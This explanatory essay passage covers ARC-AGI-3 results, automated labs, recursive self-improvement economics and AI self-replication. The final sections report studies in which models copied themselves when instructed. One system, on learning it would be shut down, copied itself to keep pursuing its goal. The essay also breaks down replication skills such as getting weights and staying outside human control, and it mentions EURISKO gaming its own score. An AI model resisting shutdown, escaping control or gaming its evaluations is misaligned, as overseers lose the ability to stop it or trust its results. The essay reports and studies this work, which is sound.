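| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness, maximum effort |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness, high effort |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the earlier part of a conversation that gets too long.

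With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the standard run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. In the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

OpenAI had already found this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was so low that the company investigated. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history let Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

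TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many news reports used. Astra's score is still about eight times as high as Sol's on that comparison.

A model's score can also reflect human work built into its harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Decoder reports that Chollet's rule excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark and allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as the testers publish the settings and the cost. Astra's adapter seems to meet this rule.

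The standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players also kept their train of thought from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

### How Astra explored

On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize staff had thought that an AI might solve the games but would need to explore much more than a person does.

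The comparison counts only moves in the game, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. That thinking is expensive, and the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

The third step of the loop is unusually clear in Astra's records. Astra turned each game into a compact notation of its own, with codes for where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. With another harness that let it run code, it wrote programs as it played. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

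Other developers require their agents to do that last check. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Retrodict, which records every frame and has to show that a proposed rule explains the recorded history before it makes another move. If the proposed rule is that red blocks are walls, an agent can search its record for a time when it walked through one. This can rule out a wrong rule without using any moves.

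The leaderboard also lists a self-reported score of 100% on the 25 public games. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore by writing programs, counts 183 levels in those games. The score is weak evidence of a general ability to explore, because developers can study the public games in advance. ARC Prize itself released software that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### Why ARC Prize does not treat the score as proof of AGI

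ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a machine was an AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which isn't true of customers or weather. An agent exploring a new city or a new field of science also has to judge for itself when it has found something valuable, whereas the games show when a level is complete.

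In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing sceptic, calls the model impressive and feels vindicated that it builds symbolic world models, which he had recommended for years. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

Training on similar tasks is another reason for caution. ARC Prize suspects that developers' models had practised heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, the model used the puzzles' correct colour code without being given it. Hidden games stop a model from memorising the answers, but a company could still generate millions of similar games and train on those. This is hard to rule out for Astra because, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how it works.

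I wouldn't push that objection too far.

A model that had practised on similar games would still have to work out the rules of each hidden game, and Astra did so in fewer moves than most of the successful players.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports its results on office, legal and coding tasks but gives no ARC-AGI-3 score. Scores on the adapter have almost no room to improve, so a score on the standard harness would be more interesting.

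### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

A player who makes a mistake in ARC-AGI-3 can restart the level, but a robot that drops a plate can't start over. On 25 November the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model had five practice runs per task, could save instructions for itself and then faced unfamiliar scenes.

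All nine models got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest overall, with 71 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the original Astra. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. To explore, a machine has to know what to try next, carry out the attempt and survive it.

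Laboratories avoid some of this difficulty by giving the machine a small, orderly environment. In 2020 Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool had a mobile robot search for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

The robot's software used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how well each untested mixture will work and how uncertain that estimate is. One common rule is to add the two numbers and test the mixture with the highest total. If mixture A should produce 10 units of gas, give or take 1, and mixture B should produce 8, give or take 5, their totals are 11 and 13, so the software tries B. If B then produces only 6 units, the software lowers its estimates for similar mixtures and may go back to A.

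The chemists in Liverpool set the goal and chose the possible ingredients. The software picked the mixtures within those limits, and the robot worked without waiting for a person to approve each batch. This is real exploration, but the robot could not decide that hydrogen was the wrong thing to look for.

Somebody also has to check the machine's apparent findings. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had selected the targets with the help of computer predictions. The A-Lab's software proposed the recipes, and when one failed it used the result to choose another. Software also judged from X-ray measurements whether each attempt had succeeded.

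The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the results and argued in 2024 that none of the compounds was new, because the automated analysis had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. If they are right, the loop ran smoothly but relied on bad observations. Ross King and colleagues had been more careful with Adam, a robot that proposed and tested ideas about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. They confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments before publishing in 2009.

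### An AI-planned drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover made what NASA calls the first AI-planned drives on another world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude to plan the route. Human planners normally do this by placing waypoints, no more than about 100 metres apart, where the rover picks up new instructions. They can't steer it live because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

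Claude planned the Perseverance rover's route on Mars using orbital images and ground-slope data. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending any commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. The second drive took two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

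JPL's engineers set the task, Claude chose the route, and the engineers checked the plan. NASA doesn't credit Claude with choosing the rover's destination or deciding what was worth studying there. The rover's own software compared short path options as it drove, so Claude wasn't reacting to each rock. In the exploration loop, Claude made one careful choice of action, using observations that other machines had already collected.

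Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, expects future systems to handle drives of a kilometre or more and to search huge numbers of rover images for features that might interest the scientists. Such a system would influence what the mission looks at as well as how the rover gets there, though in her description it would still report what it finds to a science team.

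## How a machine could improve its own technology

Planning a route across Mars didn't make Claude better at planning routes. In the popular story, an intelligent machine uses what it learns to build better technology, including better versions of itself, and each version builds the next one faster. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave this idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

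### Good's argument and where it can fail

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then goes as follows:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design even better machines.
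4. Those machines design better ones still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

People may never manage the first step. Good thought they would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning. Engineers have since made a lot of progress with language models without such a theory.

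The second step compares the machine with one person, but hundreds or thousands of people work on a leading AI model. A machine could be a better designer than any one of them and still achieve less than all of them together. Many copies of the machine might match the whole group, if there are enough chips to run them.

The third step produces only a design. Somebody still has to pay for chips, electricity and test runs, and let the machine use them. The step also works only if a machine that designs better than its makers can improve on what they made. That is plausible if they succeeded through skill, but less plausible if they found a design by luck that nobody understands.

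The fourth step fails if the gains shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine could improve itself forever and never gain more than 20 points in total. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself.

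Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that Good's conclusion doesn't follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something it needs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that becomes infinite in a finite time. They are more interested in a weaker possibility they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or computing power.

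### Changing itself, helping people and working alone

"Self-improvement" can mean that a system changes itself, helps people build its successor, or builds its successor alone. A program that can change itself may still be far from able to build its successor alone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Zhang and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of versions of itself, picks one, has it propose a change and tests the result on programming tasks. Versions that work join the archive and can be picked and changed in turn. The agent changes its harness, the code around its language model, but not the model itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that parts of the search process also stay the same, so the system doesn't rewrite everything that makes it improve.

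AIDE², from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions that an automated experimenter uses. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), it ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. But nobody showed that the later versions were better at making improvements. Researchers could test this by giving an early and a late version the same unfamiliar program and the same budget, then comparing how much each improves it. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that some systems do get better at producing later updates, though only in limited settings, and that existing studies don't establish reliably accelerating improvement.

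These systems also need a trustworthy score. EURISKO, a 1981 program that revised its own rules, had a rule that raised its own value by listing itself as one of the discoverers of other useful rules. AIDE² used hidden tests to catch this kind of cheating, which became rarer but didn't disappear.

Most of the evidence from AI companies concerns systems that help people. Kirgis and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI's "RSI Index" (for recursive self-improvement) covers jobs such as fixing research systems and running experiments. Sol scored 57.9% on it, and its predecessor scored 41.7%. Huxiu warns that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks or their weights, and that the score doesn't mean Sol is 57.9% of the way to improving itself.

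No public evidence shows a system building a better successor alone, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues call "Recursive AI".

### When progress speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement ∝ L^a × S^(1−b)

Here S is the level of the technology, such as how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and L is research effort. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. With a = 0.6, doubling the effort gives about 1.5 times the output (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly progress gets harder. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which the technology improves each year:

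growth rate ∝ L^a ÷ S^b

If research effort stays fixed and b = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% each time the technology doubles (2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71). To keep growth steady, a laboratory would have to increase its effort by 78% for every doubling (2^(0.5/0.6) ≈ 1.78). Laboratories have usually done this by hiring more people and buying more equipment.

When AI does the research, better technology also means more research effort. If L rises in proportion to S, we can replace one with the other:

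growth rate ∝ S^(a−b)

Growth then speeds up only if a is greater than b. The table shows what happens with a = 0.6 and two values of b, assuming the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate per doubling | +7% | −13% |
| Time for 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time for 2nd doubling | 11.2 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for 5th doubling | 9.1 months | 20.9 months |
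| Time for 11th doubling | 6 months | 48 months |
| Total time for first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20 years |

With b = 0.5, the doublings shorten so much that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. No real technology can do that, so the formula must stop applying at some point. With b = 0.8, growth keeps slowing, but the technology still becomes about a thousand times better in 20 years.

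Both values of b are only illustrations. Real values are hard to measure, and a modest error can turn acceleration into slowdown.

### What computing power does to the result

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose effort depends equally on both:

L = √(research labour × computing power)

If AI labour grows in proportion to S while computing power stays fixed, L grows only as the square root of S. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(0.3−0.5), or S^(−0.2). Each time S doubles, the growth rate falls by 13% instead of rising by 7%, so a shortage of chips slows growth that would otherwise accelerate.

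On a more pessimistic assumption, if every idea needed its own experiment and experiments already occupied every chip, extra thinking would add nothing, and the growth rate would fall by 29% per doubling, as it does with fixed effort. But better researchers can learn more from each experiment, as in the example of the eight switches.

Economists don't yet know how far thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure this from changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

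OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026. Its paper *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other things to try, which suggests that chips were scarcer than ideas.

Some better algorithms also need bigger computers before they help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With A = 10 and T = 10, capability is 100. Doubling only A leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. Under these conditions, an AI could discover much better algorithms and have to wait years for the computing power to benefit from them.

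AI may also run out of improvements in the parts of the job it does best. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of limit to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until some part that AI can't improve holds everything back.

### Factories and slow steps

Software can change overnight, but new chips take much longer. Suppose it takes a year to design a chip and two years to prepare the factory, make the chip and install it. If an AI finishes the design in a day, the whole cycle shrinks from three years to about two, and designing even faster could save at most one more day.

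This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow steps in a process limit how much it gains from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code.

Peter Bentley of University College London thinks this kind of dependence is a basic problem for self-improvement. He argues in elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* that a system can't keep improving unless it can also improve its training, expand its hardware and pass demanding tests in the real world. His point applies to a program working alone, not to one working with a rich company that has people to order the chips and build the data centres.

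Better AI may also help to pay for more computing power by bringing in revenue and investment, and that computing power helps to produce still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that it can support acceleration even when better algorithms alone can't. But it runs more slowly than the software loop and depends on people's consent. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Factories that could build more factories without human workers would loosen the limits on this loop, but nobody has built such a factory yet.

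### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating. Algorithmic efficiency (how little computing is needed for a given level of ability) has roughly tripled each year, and they assume that research effort has too. In steady growth, equal rates imply that a and b are equal. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how much a better model adds to research effort, and a one-for-one relationship is only an assumption.

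The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. One estimate is that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points. On that estimate, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, research effort would have to at least double over those 4.5 points, which is about 15% more effort per point.

They estimate the actual figure using data from Anthropic, whose staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit was around zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, effort grows by about half while efficiency doubles. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

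The staff probably overestimated their productivity, which would make the true average lower than 9%. But early coding assistants helped researchers little, so the latest of the 16 index points in that average may represent a much larger gain than the first. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What the companies report

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The typical researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

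Those figures measure how much work the agents do but give little information about its value. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers, and says people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale a system up.

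Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were each merging roughly eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This measures how much code people accepted, not whether it made the models better. Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. In April, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

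Therandomarchivist's blog post *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and Brin meant researchers and models working together on the next models. The same post says that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November. Neither Brin's remark nor OpenAI's rating shows that a system can build its successor without people.

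### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is more recent. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reports the findings of an 11-week investigation for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. The investigation covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, staffing and training compute, and included interviews with about 15 employees.

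METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

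The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the finding applies to "well specified tasks". Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check why METR attributes so much of the change to AI.

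Anthropic's estimate had been lower. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the company estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which stops short of a sustained doubling. He adds that the released models alone could still support the view that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump. The case for a doubling depends on models the public can't use.

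Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's systems therefore belong among those that help people, even if they help a great deal.

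Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration is more significant than it sounds. She works at METR but didn't work on the investigation or see the redacted evidence. If training compute isn't growing faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so she estimates that labour has sped up about tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

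Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with their best internal model. But that number came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of such gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people probably still misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, partly for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

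METR's result doesn't contradict the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who asked whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. METR measured how fast a company improved its models while it could keep adding both. In the simple model with a = 0.6, a 3.2-fold jump in research effort doubles the growth rate (3.2^0.6 ≈ 2). If effort then stays at that level and b = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% when the technology next doubles. A year at double speed could therefore be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration or the result of one very useful tool. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the pace keeps rising at a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

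### When the agents had to do the research

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer a research question by themselves. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that weren't yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and access to the web. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

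The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were bad. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1, which the authors considered clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and had spent less than half their model budget by the end.

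The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. Many of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched what the human reviewers later said, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, had nearly all the same problems. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's internal models, so a repeat with newer models could well go better.

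Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat expert humans at optimising small language models and at training a stronger model with help from weaker ones. An agent can try thousands of changes and keep whatever raises the score, but it can't use this method to judge whether a question is worth asking.

### Whether this takes general intelligence

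A system doesn't need to be an AGI to improve AI. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop depends only on abilities that help researchers find better algorithms. A program with those abilities could contribute to the loop even if it were useless at everything else. A fairly narrow system could therefore help people build a general one.

Such a system might also accelerate without becoming much more general. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes a model 10% better at office work, the second makes it 5% better and the third 2%. Each doubling could come sooner than the last but improve the model's office work less. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and slower progress on messier work.

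Building a successor without human help seems to require broader abilities. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment could write the code, but they lacked the judgement to drop a bad plan or recognise weak evidence. A system with that judgement would probably be useful in other sciences too, though to build a successor it wouldn't need every ability on a list for AGI.

Making better chips, robots and power stations would take further skills, as well as people or machines to do the work. But progress in software could carry over less predictably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover how to learn efficiently from few examples and update its weights during use, which current language models generally can't do.

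## How an AI program could copy itself

An AI that never improved could still copy itself. AI companies already copy their models every day. When more customers log on, software loads the same weights onto more machines, and when demand drops, it frees those machines for other work. People own the machines and decide how many copies to run, whereas in the popular story the program copies itself without needing anyone's approval.

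### What a working copy consists of

A working copy of a language-model agent needs four things:

- the weights;
- software, meaning the harness and the program that runs the model;
- hardware with enough memory for the weights and enough speed to be useful;
- upkeep, which includes paying for electricity or rent, fixing faults and restarting the program after a crash.

A model's weights are ordinary files, so they are easy to copy. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film on DVD. Many models of this size are free to download. It is harder to get the model running on a suitable machine and to keep it running.

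Size makes the biggest models much harder to copy. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At half a byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 2.5 terabytes. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that even a few hundred gigabytes moving around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Few computers outside a data centre could run a model that large.

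Some agents can avoid this problem by leaving the model out of the copy. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, in which a few text files define the agent, which relies on an outside model for its reasoning. Such an agent can reproduce by copying only the text files. The new agent has the same instructions and memories as the old one, but either one stops working if it loses access to a model.

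Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai wouldn't count that as a full copy. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), they require a copy to be running, to do everything the original can (including copying itself again) and to be able to survive without the original. For this reason they mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. If an agent relies on a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can stop the agent and all its copies by switching off the model.

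By this definition, even a brilliant machine can't copy itself if it has no access to its own weights.

### Worms copy themselves without intelligence

A computer worm spreads by copying itself between machines without anyone's help, as Zhou and Freeman (2026) explain in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. In November 1988, a worm written by graduate student Robert Tappan Morris reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It kept copying itself onto machines that already had it, until many were too slow to use.

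The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. A 4.5-gigabyte AI model is about 12 million times as large. The number of machines infected with Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most vulnerable computers. Slammer couldn't answer a question or learn anything, so copying doesn't require general intelligence.

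Worms can be this simple because the computers they infect already have everything they need, and the owners pay for the electricity. But a worm works only on the kinds of machine its author prepared it for. A language model might work out how to run on an unfamiliar machine, so general ability would help it spread to more kinds. General ability would also help a program that had to earn money to pay for its computers.

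### Four things that people call self-replication

Reports about self-replicating AI often merge four different claims:

- A system copies itself when somebody tells it to.
- A system copies itself although nobody told it to.
- A copy keeps running for a long time without human help.
- The number of copies grows, because new ones appear faster than old ones disappear.

A system that copies itself when asked may have no tendency to do so unprompted. One that does copy itself unprompted may produce a copy that crashes an hour later. A copy could also run for years without making another.

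For a population to grow, each copy has to earn more than it costs to run. Suppose a copy earns $60 a day from online work, costs $48 a day to run and needs $120 to set up another copy. It saves $12 a day, so it can pay for a new copy every ten days. If its earnings fall to $48 a day, it can keep running but can never pay for another copy. The table starts with one copy and assumes that every new copy finds the same work and none fails.

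| Daily earnings per copy | Daily savings | Days to fund a new copy | Copies after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $12 | 10 | 1,024 |
| $54 | $6 | 20 | 32 |
| $50 | $2 | 60 | 2 |
| $48 | $0 | Never | 1 |

If each copy's earnings fell by 10%, from $60 to $54 a day, there would be 32 copies after 100 days instead of 1,024. Some fall is likely, because the copies would compete for the same jobs. If every 100 extra copies lowered each copy's earnings by $1 a day, growth would stop at about 1,200 copies.

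Growth also depends on how many copies are lost. With earnings of $60, each copy that survives ten days can fund one more. If more than half crash or get deleted in that time, the survivors can't replace them all and the population shrinks. A program on hijacked computers pays no rent, but it still has to replace the copies that the computers' owners remove.

### What the Fudan systems did

In December 2024 the Fudan group reported that two models had made working copies of themselves, one from Meta in five of ten trials and one from Alibaba in nine of ten. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* noted at the time that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. In March 2025 Pan and colleagues published results for 32 systems, each combining a different model with the same harness.

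The researchers told each system to replicate itself but didn't tell it how. The trials took place in isolated software environments on a server. A trial counted as a success if a new copy of both the model and its harness was running and responded to queries. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. Larger models tended to do better, with success rates rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

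Each system had only ten trials, so these rates are very rough. A 10% rate means one success, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Still, the models that succeeded ranked well below the best models of the time, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their stronger models could do only a few of the tasks that replication involves. Pan and colleagues complain that the companies didn't publish enough about their harnesses for others to repeat those tests. A different harness or task could explain the disagreement, so a model's failure on one test doesn't prove that it can't copy itself.

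The main results are about AI programs that were told to copy themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* made this point about the group's earlier paper, saying it shouldn't be surprising that AI can do what it's told.

Pan and colleagues also report cases without an explicit instruction to copy. While working on an unrelated task, a system learned that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself so that it could keep pursuing a long-term goal. This is what the argument about the chess robot predicts. But the researchers designed the situation to test for this behavior, so the result shows that it can happen under those conditions, not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

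The trials also provide little evidence about whether a copy could sustain itself. The researchers ended each one when the system reported that it had finished or its time ran out, so no copy had to earn enough to cover its running costs for a month. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the earlier paper, accepts that the system copied its weights and harness and adapted when it ran into errors, but says this didn't technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation.

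### The UK's tests of separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute divides autonomous replication into four abilities: getting the model's weights, starting a copy on new computers, obtaining money or computing power for more copies, and keeping the copies running outside human control for long periods. The last two cover most of the upkeep that the Fudan trials left out.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test these abilities, and ran five frontier models on it in 2025. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but could do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Identity checks matter because a program that can't open an account may have no legal way to rent a computer or get paid.

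The institute later reported that success on component tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. It also said that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating under real-world conditions.

A system that scores 60% on the separate parts of replication can have a much lower chance of completing the whole job. If replication took four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13% of the time (0.6^4 ≈ 0.13). Retrying failed steps would raise that figure, unless a failure alerted somebody. An average can also hide a step that the system almost never gets right, much as Hendrycks and colleagues' total score can hide a complete lack of lasting memory.

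According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported in May 2026 that models had copied themselves between computers in an experiment. The article also quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who objected that such test systems are "like soft jelly".

### Anthropic's experiments with small models

In October 2026 Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published experiments on models small enough to run outside data centres. They warned that such models may be only months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. If they did, there would be no central way to shut down all the copies.

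One experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers divided a Google model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes, and a million-token job takes a month. A copy that slow probably couldn't earn much money.

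In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan reports that small models got better at setup when earlier copies left them notes, with their success rate rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights didn't change, so this is the kind of learning Brockman means when he praises scratchpads.

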